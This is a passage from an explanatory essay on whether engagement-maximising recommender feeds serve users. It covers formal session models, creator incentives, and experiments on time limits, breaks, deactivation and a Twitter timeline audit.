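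This second kind of gap can arise without impulsive behaviour. Suppose someone wants to learn how to mend a tap, and p is zero. A compact tutorial has a value of 5 per video and a span of 0.5, so she watches 2 videos and gains 8. A drawn-out series has a value of 2 and a span of 0.8, so she watches 5 videos and gains 5. The series takes longer to give her what she came for, but a platform that maximises engagement will choose it. Bedtime limits and break reminders would not help her, because she is already in full control of her viewing.

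The theorem also indicates when engagement is safe to maximise. If no content is very moreish, longer sessions come mainly from longer wanted phases. If all content is also worth about the same per item, a longer wanted phase is worth more in total. Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let a be the highest moreishness the platform can reach, and suppose that every value lies within b of some typical value v₀. The utility that the user loses when the platform maximises engagement is then at most

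2b × (length of the session that is best for her) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

Suppose that v₀ is 3, b is 0.1, and the best session is 5 items long and worth about 10 to her. If moreishness never exceeds 0.1, she loses at most about 1.3. If it can reach 0.5, the limit rises to 4.1. If it can reach 0.9, the limit is 28.9, which is more than the best session is worth to her, so it guarantees nothing. The conditions concern moreishness and value, and a designer who could observe those would have little need to rely on engagement. The guarantee is most useful for deciding which products to examine more closely. A library of recorded lectures could plausibly meet the conditions, but an endless feed of short clips probably does not.

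### Mixing content and offering choices

A platform can move around its manifold by changing the proportions of different kinds of content. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if each item comes at random from one of several sources, the feed behaves like a single source whose moreishness, span and value are weighted averages of those of the individual sources. However, the user's utility from the mixed feed is not the average of the utilities she would get from each source alone.

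Celebrity gossip might have a moreishness of 0.9 and science videos 0.1, with the two otherwise equal at v = 3 and q = 0.8. A feed of only gossip gives sessions of 14 items and a utility of 1. Replacing one item in ten with a science video lowers the moreishness to 0.82, which shortens the session to 9.6 items and raises the utility to 5.4. Replacing half of the gossip gives 6 items and a utility of 9, and replacing the rest adds only another 0.9. The first few substitutions raise utility the most because system 1 keeps the user scrolling only while every item is tempting, so even an occasional dull one gives system 2 a chance to close the app.

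Some platforms let users add reminders to take a break to their feeds, and the model can treat these as another kind of item. A reminder tempts nobody, has little value, and does not satisfy the user's appetite for content. If one in ten items in the gossip feed were a reminder, with moreishness 0, value 0 and span 1, utility would rise from 1 to 5.2. The same reminders would lower utility in the science feed from 9.9 to 9.3, because they take up time and there is little temptation to interrupt. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that designers cannot judge a feature such as autoplay or a break reminder separately from the content around it.

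All of this assumes that the content stays the same while users respond to it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a large short-video platform where the content changed. The platform ran a campaign of short videos in which celebrities encouraged people to go to sleep, and it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase in engagement persisted for weeks after the campaign ended.

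Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, which had shown some users little celebrity content and so had little evidence of whether they liked it. The reminders provided that evidence, and the system then showed those users more celebrity videos. They describe this as correcting the system's mistaken beliefs about users' true preferences. But their evidence is that people watched more at hours when the campaign was trying to get them to bed, so the system may equally have learned which videos these users find hardest to resist. For the model, this means a designer cannot predict the effect of a break from the break's moreishness and value alone, since the break may also change the items that follow.

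A platform can also let the user pick her next item from several. People usually expect more options to help until they become overwhelming, in which case engagement would be a reasonable guide to the best number. Kleinberg and colleagues add temptation to this account. Choosing interrupts system 1, but each preview may set it off again. If one does, the user takes that item at once. If none does, she uses system 2 to pick the best option or leave. When each preview has a 10% chance of tempting her, the chance that at least one will is 19% with two options and 65% with ten.

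Suppose half of all items are worth 1 to her and half are worth 4, with W = 1 and q = 0.8. By the paper's formulas, her utility is highest with four options, at 11.3, and her sessions then last about 5.5 items. Engagement is highest with 21 options, when her sessions last about 13 items and her utility is 0.2, and with 22 options she would stay away.

More choice can also have the opposite effect. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants exactly one item (q = 0), previews have only a 1% chance of tempting her, and items are worth either 1.011 or 1.05 with equal probability.

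| Options offered | Items consumed | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.0204 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.0220 |

With a single option, she takes whatever is there, because even the poorer item is worth slightly more than the time it takes, even allowing for the small risk of staying too long. A second option increases that risk enough that the poorer item is no longer worth taking. She now leaves if both options are poor, which happens a quarter of the time, but she is also more likely to see a good one. Her utility rises by about 8% while her consumption falls by nearly a quarter. The gain is tiny in absolute terms, and the numbers are chosen to produce it. Still, a launch test that measured consumption would reject a change that benefits the user.

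### How well the assumptions hold

Kleinberg and colleagues show under what conditions engagement and utility diverge. They did not measure moreishness, span or value on any platform, so their results don't show how often this happens or how much it harms people. It therefore matters which of the model's simplifications affect its conclusions.

The model treats items as independent draws from the same pool, and the reflective side as either wanting more or completely done, but actual interest usually fades. In an alternative version, each item is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, and the user plans to leave after a certain point. The general pattern is the same, but engagement no longer rises smoothly with moreishness. If v is 3 and each item is worth 80% of the previous one, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 shortens the average session from 6 items to 5.5, because the user sees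 the greater risk and plans to leave one item sooner. Raising p to 0.9 lengthens the session to 10 items. A test of a small increase in moreishness could therefore suggest that it reduces engagement, when a larger increase would raise it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a 2025 paper that generalises the model, also allows for other patterns of session length. Dependence between items is harder to handle. If tapping on one gossip video brings ten more, the unbroken runs that hold a user become longer, and the favourable result about mixtures no longer applies.

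The assumption that the reflective side predicts correctly has a larger effect. Because the user stays away whenever she expects to lose, nobody in the model is worse off on average for having the app, though she may be worse off than she would be with different content. A user who underestimates temptation can be worse off for having the app. Suppose that p is 0.95 in the example with v = 3, but she believes it is 0.9. She opens the app expecting to stay for 14 items and gain 1, but on average she stays for 24 and loses 9.

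In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recorded about 2,000 American adults' use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on Android phones, and repeatedly asked them to predict their use over the following weeks. The control group underestimated its use by an average of 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%. An error of that size would matter little in the example, where a user who expected 15 items and no gain would stay for 15.6 and lose 0.6. But the researchers reminded participants of their recent use before asking for predictions, and most people get no such reminder when they pick up a phone. The average can also hide individuals who are far more mistaken.

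The model also leaves out habits. Allcott and colleagues tested whether use is habit-forming by paying a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of the same apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Today's use therefore increases tomorrow's. The participants predicted this effect accurately but hardly acted on it. The researchers' model predicts that someone who took the habit into account would start to cut back as soon as she heard about the coming payments, but participants' response was only 12% of the predicted amount. The participants were volunteers, and the study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, so the exact figures may not apply to other people and times.

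The model is probably too optimistic because it leaves out habits. A visit that gives the user a utility of 1 today may make tomorrow's visit harder to refuse, and the formula doesn't count that harm. Habits may also make users' exit less sudden, since a person with a strong habit may keep opening an app that she would never start using now. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness covers only part of what people mean by addiction, and they leave habits to later work.

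The outside option may change too. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) analyses a model in which the content an app shows affects the user's later interest in the app. In one invented example, Instagram's best policy becomes more addictive when its competitors adopt more addictive content. If users would otherwise spend much of their time on other companies' products, W depends partly on those companies' choices, and a platform that treats W as fixed will misjudge how people respond.

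Finally, the basic model has only one type of user. Suppose two people use the same feed, with v = 3 and q = 0.8, but one has a moreishness of 0.2 and the other 0.9. The first has sessions of 5.25 items and gains 9.75, while the second has sessions of 14 items and gains 1. If they visit equally often, nearly three quarters of the items in the log come from the person who benefits less. A ranking system trained on that log would learn mainly from the second person and apply what it learned to both. With many users whose outside options differ, the sudden collapse in engagement also becomes a gradual decline, as people leave one after another while those who remain have longer sessions.

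### How creators respond to what the platform rewards

So far the platform has chosen from existing content, but creators also adapt to whatever attracts an audience. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this competition. Each creator makes one item and decides how much effort to put into quality, which benefits users, and into gaming tricks, which harm them. Both increase engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. The platform recommends the most engaging item that the user would be willing to consume, meaning one that gives her at least zero utility. One of the paper's examples translates the session model directly, with quality standing for span and tricks for moreishness.

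In a simple version of the model, engagement = quality + tricks and utility = quality − tricks + 1. The user refuses any item with utility below zero. A creator who adds no quality can therefore add up to 1 unit of tricks, for an engagement of 1. A creator who adds 0.5 units of quality can add up to 1.5 units of tricks, for an engagement of 2. Higher quality lets creators add more tricks without losing the user, and competition gives them a reason to add as many as they can. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are alike and tricks cost something, items with more tricks have at least as much quality as items with fewer. This competition should produce items like a well-researched video with a lurid title.

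They looked for this pattern in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, using how angry a post's author seemed to measure tricks and the number of likes to measure quality. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political posts in the chronological feed, it was indistinguishable from zero. This is weak support, and likes are a doubtful measure of quality. If people like angry posts because they are angry, the same correlation would appear without any extra effort from the author.

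In this model, ranking by engagement can be worse for users than recommending at random. If users are alike and an item that took no effort is still worth something to them, random recommendations always leave them better off. In the simple version, a creator whom the platform picks at random has no reason to put effort into quality or tricks, and the user gets a plain item worth 1. If tricks take no effort and the platform ranks by engagement, creators add them until the user's utility is zero. With two types of user who differ in their tolerance for tricks, either method can be better for users.

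Engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than quality ranking when there are many types of user with very different tolerances. Each creator then aims at one type and invests little in quality because the audience is so small. When all users are alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking. So a company that cares only about engagement might have a reason to reward quality, if its users are varied enough and it can measure quality.

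Immorlica and colleagues also find that when users are alike, making tricks harder lowers the average quality of what people consume, because creators still need the tricks to win and have less effort left for quality. The researchers infer that publishing a ranking formula, which makes it easier to game, could improve quality. That would support X's decision to publish its weights, but users would not necessarily benefit. In this model, quality is highest when tricks take no effort, but the user's utility is then zero because the tricks cancel out everything she gains from the quality.

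These results assume that users can judge an item before they consume it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The simplification is serious for clickbait, because a misleading headline works only on people who cannot yet see the content. Those people would sometimes end up with negative utility, as the user who underestimates temptation does.

A platform that ignores engagement and shows people only what is relevant to them can end up with poor content. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) shows this in another model of creators. If the platform recommends whatever belongs to a viewer's preferred category regardless of quality, creators gain nothing from effort, and quality collapses. Adding a minimum standard of quality gives them a reason to work, because good work is rewarded with a larger audience. But that audience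 can include viewers who care less about the category, and some of them receive items that are not worth their attention. These viewers lose time, but their attention is part of the reward that leads creators to make better content for everyone else.

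## Testing whether people use a product more than they want to

Session lengths alone cannot show whether a feed serves its users. Kleinberg and colleagues use their model to suggest cheap tests that need only a short survey, a different analysis of the logs or a small change to the product. They have not run these tests on a platform's data. Economists have run more expensive experiments, in which they paid people to use apps less or offered them limits on their use.

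### Asking about satisfaction after a session

A platform can ask people at the end of a session how happy they are with the time they spent, then plot the average answer against session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the shape of this curve depends on whether span (q) exceeds moreishness (p), and on whether an item's value (v) is more than twice what the user could gain elsewhere in the same time (W).

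The log does not show where the wanted phase of a session ended. If p and q are equal, then among sessions of the same length, it is equally likely to have ended after any item. Each extra item in a session then adds half a wanted item on average. This raises utility by v/2, but the time spent on the extra item lowers it by W, so utility rises with length only if v is more than 2W. If q is larger than p, long sessions tend to be long because the user wanted more, and beyond some length utility always rises. If p is larger than q, they tend to be long because the user could not stop, and beyond some length utility always falls. If v is also less than 2W in this case, utility falls from the start.

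When p and q differ, the average utility of a session of t items is

v × [tβᵗ/(βᵗ − 1) − 1/(β − 1)] − Wt, where β = q/p

The part in square brackets is the average number of wanted items. The table shows the results for q = 0.5, p = 0.8, v = 3.5 and W = 1.

| Items in the session | Wanted items, on average | Value of the content | Utility, after subtracting the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
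| 3 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 9.0 | −1.0 |

The average number of wanted items in a session never exceeds about 2.7, however long the session, while the time spent keeps growing. A platform that sees satisfaction rise and then fall like this could conclude that its content is valuable but also very moreish. It should not conclude that users would be better off without the product, because the average session here lasts 6 items and leaves the user better off by 1.

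The same curve distinguishes the two feeds in the earlier example that had identical session lengths. With v = 3 and W = 1, a ten-item session is worth about 12.8 on the feed with p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, and about 0.2 on the feed with p = 0.8 and q = 0.6.

The wording of the question matters a great deal. A user asked whether she enjoyed the session may report the value of the content and forget the time it took. In the table, that value keeps rising up to ten items, so a platform that asked about enjoyment would see nothing wrong. It needs to ask whether the session was worth the time, or better than what she would otherwise have done.

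Differences between people can also distort the curve. Suppose two people visit equally often and neither is ever tempted. One watches 2 items on average and gains 5 from each, while the other watches 10 and gains 0.5 from each. Longer sessions are better for both. But when their sessions are combined, average utility is about 9.8 for five-item sessions and 6.1 for ten-item sessions, because nearly all the ten-item sessions are the second person's. The platform would wrongly conclude that people are watching more than they want to. Comparing long and short sessions by the same person avoids this error.

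A more direct test is to ask people how long they had wanted to stay. The user in the table wants 2 items on average and consumes 6, so 4 are unwanted. In the model, the average number of unwanted items is p/(1 − p), where p is moreishness, so her answer implies a moreishness of 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making this "regretful use" a target. A person who never opens the app has none, and where tempting items are also more enjoyable, eliminating all unwanted viewing can leave a user worse off.

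Even a small number of survey answers can help a platform decide how much to rely on engagement. If past changes that raised engagement tended to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely on engagement less.

### Comparing time per visitor with the number of visitors

If a change to the feed lengthens sessions but makes some people stay away, it has probably made the content more moreish and less useful. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a population whose outside options are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Span is 0.5, and items that are more moreish are also somewhat more valuable (v = 1 + 0.7p). Their formulas give the figures below, where the last two columns count people who stay away as zero.

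| Moreishness (p) | Items per visitor | Share of people who visit | Items per person | Utility per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 100% | 2.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 2.67 | 92% | 2.45 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 80% | 2.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 4.33 | 38% | 1.63 | 0.15 |

A team that looked only at items per visitor would see an improvement in every row. The falling share of people who visit reveals the problem. Total engagement, which combines the two measures, also falls eventually, but later than utility does. Between p = 0.25 and p = 0.4, total engagement rises by 5% while utility falls by 6%.

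On a real platform, visits may fall because a rival has launched or the holidays have begun. Changing the feed for a random group of users controls for such events, provided the test runs long enough for people to gradually stop visiting. The test also assumes that people leave when a product stops being worth their time. People who underestimate temptation or open the app out of habit may keep coming, and longer sessions with a steady number of visitors would then look like success.

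### Inserting breaks and removing autoplay

A break in the feed should make little difference to a user who still wants more, but a user kept there only by temptation may well leave. If a break always restores reflection and comes at a random point where the user would otherwise have continued, about 27% of users would leave at the break on the feed with p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, compared with about 73% on the feed with p = 0.8 and q = 0.6.

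Autoplay does the reverse, making users less likely to stop and reflect during a session. If turning it on raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a platform can track how many users add breaks to their feeds. If that number rises while the platform is optimising for engagement, the gains in engagement are probably making users worse off.

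These inferences depend on the designer being right about what a break does. People may leave because the break irritates them. The break may also change the feed, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, where videos urging people to sleep led to more late-night use.

Two experiments from 2026 tested interruptions to short-video viewing. In one, *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested an app that periodically replaced the video with a live view of the watcher, a selfie, the watcher's name or a black screen. In a laboratory study of 84 people, they found that the interruptions disrupted mindless viewing and led people to stop of their own accord. They had intended the black screen as a control, but it was the version people most wanted to use. In interviews, participants said they preferred their faint reflection in it to the camera image. People seldom want more of something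 that only annoyed them, so this preference is some evidence that they had been ready to stop, although intentions stated in a laboratory are a weak guide to later behaviour.

*Can't Stop* (2026) reports a seven-day field study with 104 participants that tested three ways to get people to stop scrolling. One was a simple pop-up prompt, and the other two were visual effects and vibrations that gradually grew stronger. The pop-up worked best, and people with low self-control benefited from it most. That fits the logic of the break test, in which a break matters most to people who keep using a product because of temptation. But participants did not always find the interventions acceptable, even when they cut screen time, so a fall in use alone does not show that a break helped.

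In a 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features from engaging ones, which suggests a better test. They call a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature is simply engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more in future. Both kinds increase time spent, but a platform could tell them apart by asking users in the afternoon whether they want autoplay on that evening, and acting on the answer. They call for more research on this distinction, partly because litigation now depends on it. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

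### Paying people to cut back and letting them set limits

*Digital Addiction*, the experiment that showed social media use to be habit-forming, also estimated how much less people would use it if they could follow their own plans. Allcott and colleagues recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use or social media. About 3.3 million people saw the advertisements, 26,101 clicked on them, 2,053 got as far as the treatments and 1,938 finished the study. The researchers excluded people who already used another app to limit their phone use, which may have removed some of those who had the most trouble controlling it.

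Every participant installed an app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded what was on the screen every five seconds. The researchers assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other. A quarter of participants received the bonus for cutting their use over three weeks, and 60% gained access to a tool that let them set a daily time limit for each app. Using the tool was optional, and any change to a limit took effect only the next day.

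The two treatments separate habit from lack of self-control. The reduction in use that remained after the bonus ended measures habit. The limits measure self-control because people set them a day ahead, before they are tempted, and someone who always did what she had planned would not need them.

Over twelve weeks, people with the limit tool used the apps in the study for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than people without it. The effect shrank only slightly over that time, so novelty is unlikely to explain it. Of those with the tool, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, people with the tool were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks.

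The researchers' model expresses temptation as an amount, γ, that a person adds to the value of each minute when she is using an app but not when she plans ahead. It expresses habit as a stock of past use:

next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

where ρ lies between 0 and 1. A larger stock makes use more attractive. If temptation disappeared for good, use would fall at once, the stock would shrink, and use would fall further.

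For every 100 minutes people cut while the bonus was running, they used the apps 34 minutes less over the next period of the same length and 21 minutes less over the one after that. If the effect kept shrinking at this rate, the later reductions would add up to about 92 minutes, almost doubling the original cut. By this rough calculation, the 22-minute reduction from the limits would grow to about 42 minutes a day in the long run. In the full model, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

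This estimate is an average over very different people. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The estimate assumes, among other things, that limits eliminate self-control problems completely. If limits eliminate only some of these problems, the true share is higher. The estimate also rises when the researchers reweight the sample to resemble the American population.

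The strongest doubts are about whether accepting a limit shows that people want to use their phones less. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) studied commitment contracts for exercise. According to Allcott and colleagues, it found that people may accept a contract to please the experimenter or because they choose carelessly. Allcott and colleagues reply that their own participants kept limits for twelve weeks, and that those who did also tended to show other signs of wanting to use their phones less.

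They also measured self-control problems without using limits, by asking people to compare the bonus with a fixed payment equal to what each person expected to earn from it. A person with no self-control problem should prefer the fixed payment, because she gets it without having to cut back. But 24% valued the bonus more, and said this was because they wanted an incentive to use their phones less. People's valuations of the bonus imply even larger self-control problems than their use of limits does.

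Take-up was high partly because the surveys asked participants about their ideal use and then encouraged them to set limits to match. The researchers expect that simply making the tool available would have had a smaller effect. Acland and Chow (2025), in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, offered players of an online game voluntary limits, and only about 25% used them. Low use of a platform's time limits is therefore weak evidence of how many people would like to play or scroll less.

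Asking people to set a limit may also change their behaviour. *Hard vs. soft commitments* (Bettega, Crosetto and colleagues, 2023) found in an online gambling experiment with 1,527 people that those who had to name a strict limit took fewer risks, even when the limit turned out not to bind them. The same effect could explain part of the 22-minute reduction, because the comparison group never heard about limits. ScienceAlert reports that in a 35-day experiment with 149 volunteers, published by Sachdeva and colleagues in 2026, smartphone use fell further on average when people chose their own target for reducing it. Choosing a target might strengthen people's motivation, so the fall in use that follows doesn't measure only how much they had been overusing their phones.

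Ruru Hoong's *Self Control and Smartphone Use* (2021) tested soft commitment devices, which people can easily override. Hoong encouraged participants to adopt these tools, and also asked how much they expected to use social media and how much use they considered ideal. They used it more than they had predicted and more than they thought ideal, and the tools helped them cut down even though they could be overridden. Allcott and colleagues describe this experiment, which was smaller than theirs, as an important precursor.

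It is less clear how strict a limit should be. In *Digital Addiction*, some participants could extend a limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others could not extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, a two-minute wait would lead a person to choose almost as she would have in advance, and she could still continue if she had a good reason. The researchers are comparing these groups in separate work.

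People can also be mistaken in wanting limits. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income people a savings account for which they chose a savings plan and a penalty for breaking it. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they chose penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems. A failed app limit does less harm, but the experiment shows that people can want and freely choose a commitment that leaves them worse off.

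### How much harm the extra use does

Although nearly a third of use is unwanted, Allcott and colleagues estimate that it costs each person only $4.62 over three weeks. The unwanted use in that time comes to about 17 hours, so the loss is about 28 cents an hour. The estimate would be higher under the session model, in which unwanted items are worthless. In the researchers' model, the value of another minute declines gradually, so people only slightly regret much of the excess.

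Across 254 million American users, this adds up to $20.3 billion a year. But the brief also cites estimates that a single platform provides $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, which is what the product is worth to people beyond what they pay for it. People can therefore use a product too much and still gain a lot from it. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and 19% thought their phone made their life worse.

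The effects on well-being were also small. Both treatments reduced the signs of addiction that people reported, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than they intended. The bonus improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Limits improved it by 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the benefit came from better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

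Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They paid a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off one platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. The sample included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Staying off Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in a review they cite improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

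Participants knew what the experiment was about, and some may have reported feeling better because they thought they should. Having the comparison group deactivate for a week reduces this problem, but the researchers can't rule it out. The study also included only people willing to leave for $25 a week, which excludes those who value the platforms most. And because deactivation removes wanted use as well as unwanted use, a null result would not show that people use the product no more than they want to. For example, the user in the first table gains 1 from an average session even though four of its six items are unwanted.

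The deactivation study also gives a reason to doubt that regret shows overuse. Most of the time people saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, went to other apps on their phones. Someone who regrets an hour of scrolling may be comparing it with an hour of reading or exercise that would never have happened. In the first table, a ten-item session leaves the user 1 worse off if her time elsewhere is worth 1 per item. If it is worth only 0.5, because she would have been scrolling through something else, the same session leaves her about 4 better off. This argument is weaker late at night, when the alternative may be sleep. A user surrounded by tempting apps might also reasonably regret using all of them.

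The data in *Digital Addiction* are from 2020, before the rapid growth of short video. The two short-video experiments from 2026 are small and test ways of interrupting people. They do not estimate how much short-video viewing is unwanted, so neither updates the 31% figure.

### When users would rather nobody used the product

People can also wish a product did not exist even when they have no trouble controlling their use of it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied TikTok and Instagram in experiments with college students, whose answers had real financial consequences. The standard measure of a platform's value to someone assumes that everyone else's use stays the same. By that measure, the students benefited from both platforms. But a platform can also harm people who don't use it, for instance because their friends exclude them.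 Accounting for this harm turned the estimated benefit into a loss, and large shares of active users preferred that the platform did not exist.

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Situation | Utility to one student |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the platform | 0 |
| Everybody uses it, including her | −2 |
| Everybody uses it except her | −6 |

She would have to be paid at least 4 to leave by herself, so the standard measure records a benefit of 4. Yet she would pay up to 2 for everybody, herself included, to leave. These choices are consistent, because she ranks the three situations in the same order in the afternoon and at midnight and picks the best one available. Unlike the late-night user, who changes her mind between the same two options, she faces different options when she decides alone and when the group decides together.

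The easy tests would miss her problem, because she keeps visiting, does not leave when a break appears, and, if asked in a survey whether the session was better than staying away, truthfully answers yes. A time limit would not help her either, because she wants other people to leave as well. Allcott and colleagues describe an American campaign, Wait Until 8th, that addresses this kind of problem. Parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age fourteen, but the pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same grade and school have signed.

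It is uncertain how widely the finding applies, because being left out may matter more to college students than to most adults. Where it does apply, the wish not to be left out probably makes self-control problems worse. When a person scrolls more than she intends, she makes the platform livelier, and her friends miss more by staying off it. This draws them in, and they then form habits of their own. *Digital Addiction* leaves out these effects between users, so if self-control problems disappeared for everybody at once, use could fall by more than its estimate of 31%.

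## Comparing what a feed shows with what people say they want

Researchers use time limits, breaks and payments to test whether people use a product for longer than they want to. A feed can also show people posts they don't want, however long they stay. To test for this, researchers can compare the posts an algorithm picked for a user with others it could have picked, and ask the user which ones they want.

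### Asking one person about two timelines

An audit of this kind compares the posts an algorithm puts at the top of a person's feed with the posts she would have seen under a simpler rule. The researchers mix the two sets, hide which set each post came from, and ask her the same questions about every post. If she tends to say yes to almost everything, this raises the scores of both sets and largely cancels out when the sets are compared.

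Showing the posts in random order also removes the effect of position, which is larger than people realise. Because of this effect, a click log partly reflects where the platform put each post. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts and asked them to select up to three of the ten posts they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to the lower half of the screenshot cut its odds of selection by about 40%, but made no detectable difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought it was. Participants rarely gave position as a reason for their choices.

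The usual simpler rule is reverse-chronological order, which shows the latest posts from accounts the person follows. Someone who follows forty angry columnists will see angry posts under almost any rule, but a researcher who looked only at the algorithm's picks would blame the algorithm. Comparing those picks with the person's chronological timeline, which is filled with the same columnists, removes the effect of whom the person follows.

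Comparing a feed with a chronological timeline doesn't fully separate the algorithm's choices from the user's. A user can follow a columnist but cannot follow only his angry posts, so an algorithm that picks those out may be choosing what she would have chosen herself. This is why the audit also has to ask her about each post. Chronological order also favours whoever posts most often, and it includes people she never chose to follow, because a retweet brings its original author into the timeline. In Twitter data from February 2023, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) counted 7,400 accounts in participants' chronological timelines that they followed and 4,800 that they did not.

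### What Twitter's algorithm chose in February 2023

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) used this design on Twitter. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their personalised timeline while hiding them from view. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets were in both timelines. Participants were then paid $10 to answer questions about all the tweets, which took about half an hour. Some took part in several of the four rounds, which gave 1,730 sets of answers.

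The researchers registered their outcomes and analysis in advance. They tested 26 outcomes, and every statistically significant result stayed significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The main results follow.

| What participants judged | Chronological | Algorithmic | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 is "not at all", 1 is "slightly") | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
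| Partisanship (0 is moderate, 2 is far left or far right) | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.24 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The standard deviations can make these differences look bigger than they are. They measure how much people's average scores vary, and averages over ten tweets vary less than single tweets do. On the original scale, an increase of 0.47 standard deviations in anger is about a fifth of the step from "not at all" to "slightly". Most tweets in both timelines were not angry, but the tweets the algorithm chose were noticeably angrier. Among political tweets alone, the increase in authors' anger was 0.75 standard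 deviations. The partisanship and hostility figures count every non-political tweet as zero, so they would rise if the algorithm showed more political tweets, even if those tweets were no more partisan or hostile.

The algorithm's picks also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side. Milli and colleagues had expected the picks to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because Twitter tests its algorithms for whether users come back. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that failed. Readers reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

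To measure stated preference, the researchers asked: "When you use Twitter, do you want to be shown tweets like [this]?" They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. Over all tweets, the algorithm's picks scored 0.023 higher than those in the chronological timeline, the equivalent of turning one tweet in 43 from "indifferent" to "yes". For political tweets, among people who had some in both timelines, the algorithm's picks scored 0.065 lower, the equivalent of turning one in fifteen from "yes" to "indifferent". In the chronological timeline, people rated political tweets about as highly as tweets in general, so the lower score does not mean that they wanted less politics.

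Twitter's own usage data make its algorithm look much better than people's stated preferences do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological timeline since 2016, and who saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. An engineer who measured preference by use would conclude that the algorithm was a great success. Judged by what people said they wanted, it was barely better than showing the latest tweets first, and for politics it was worse.

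Both measures may be accurate, because the survey measures what people think of single tweets and the records measure how long they keep going. In the session model's terms, the survey question comes closest to measuring an item's value and has little to do with moreishness. A person can want each of a hundred tweets and still wish she had stopped at twenty. The audit therefore cannot show whether the extra use was unwanted, but its results make it hard to argue that people used Twitter more because they valued its tweets much more.

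Participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% called themselves Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey. The researchers discarded answers from people who failed attention checks, but rating twenty tweets is tedious, so later answers may still be careless. Readers might also misjudge how angry a tweet's author is. Milli and colleagues checked this by having the language model GPT-4 answer the questions about the tweets' content, and the results were similar. Stated preferences can't be checked this way because the reader's answer is the only evidence of them.

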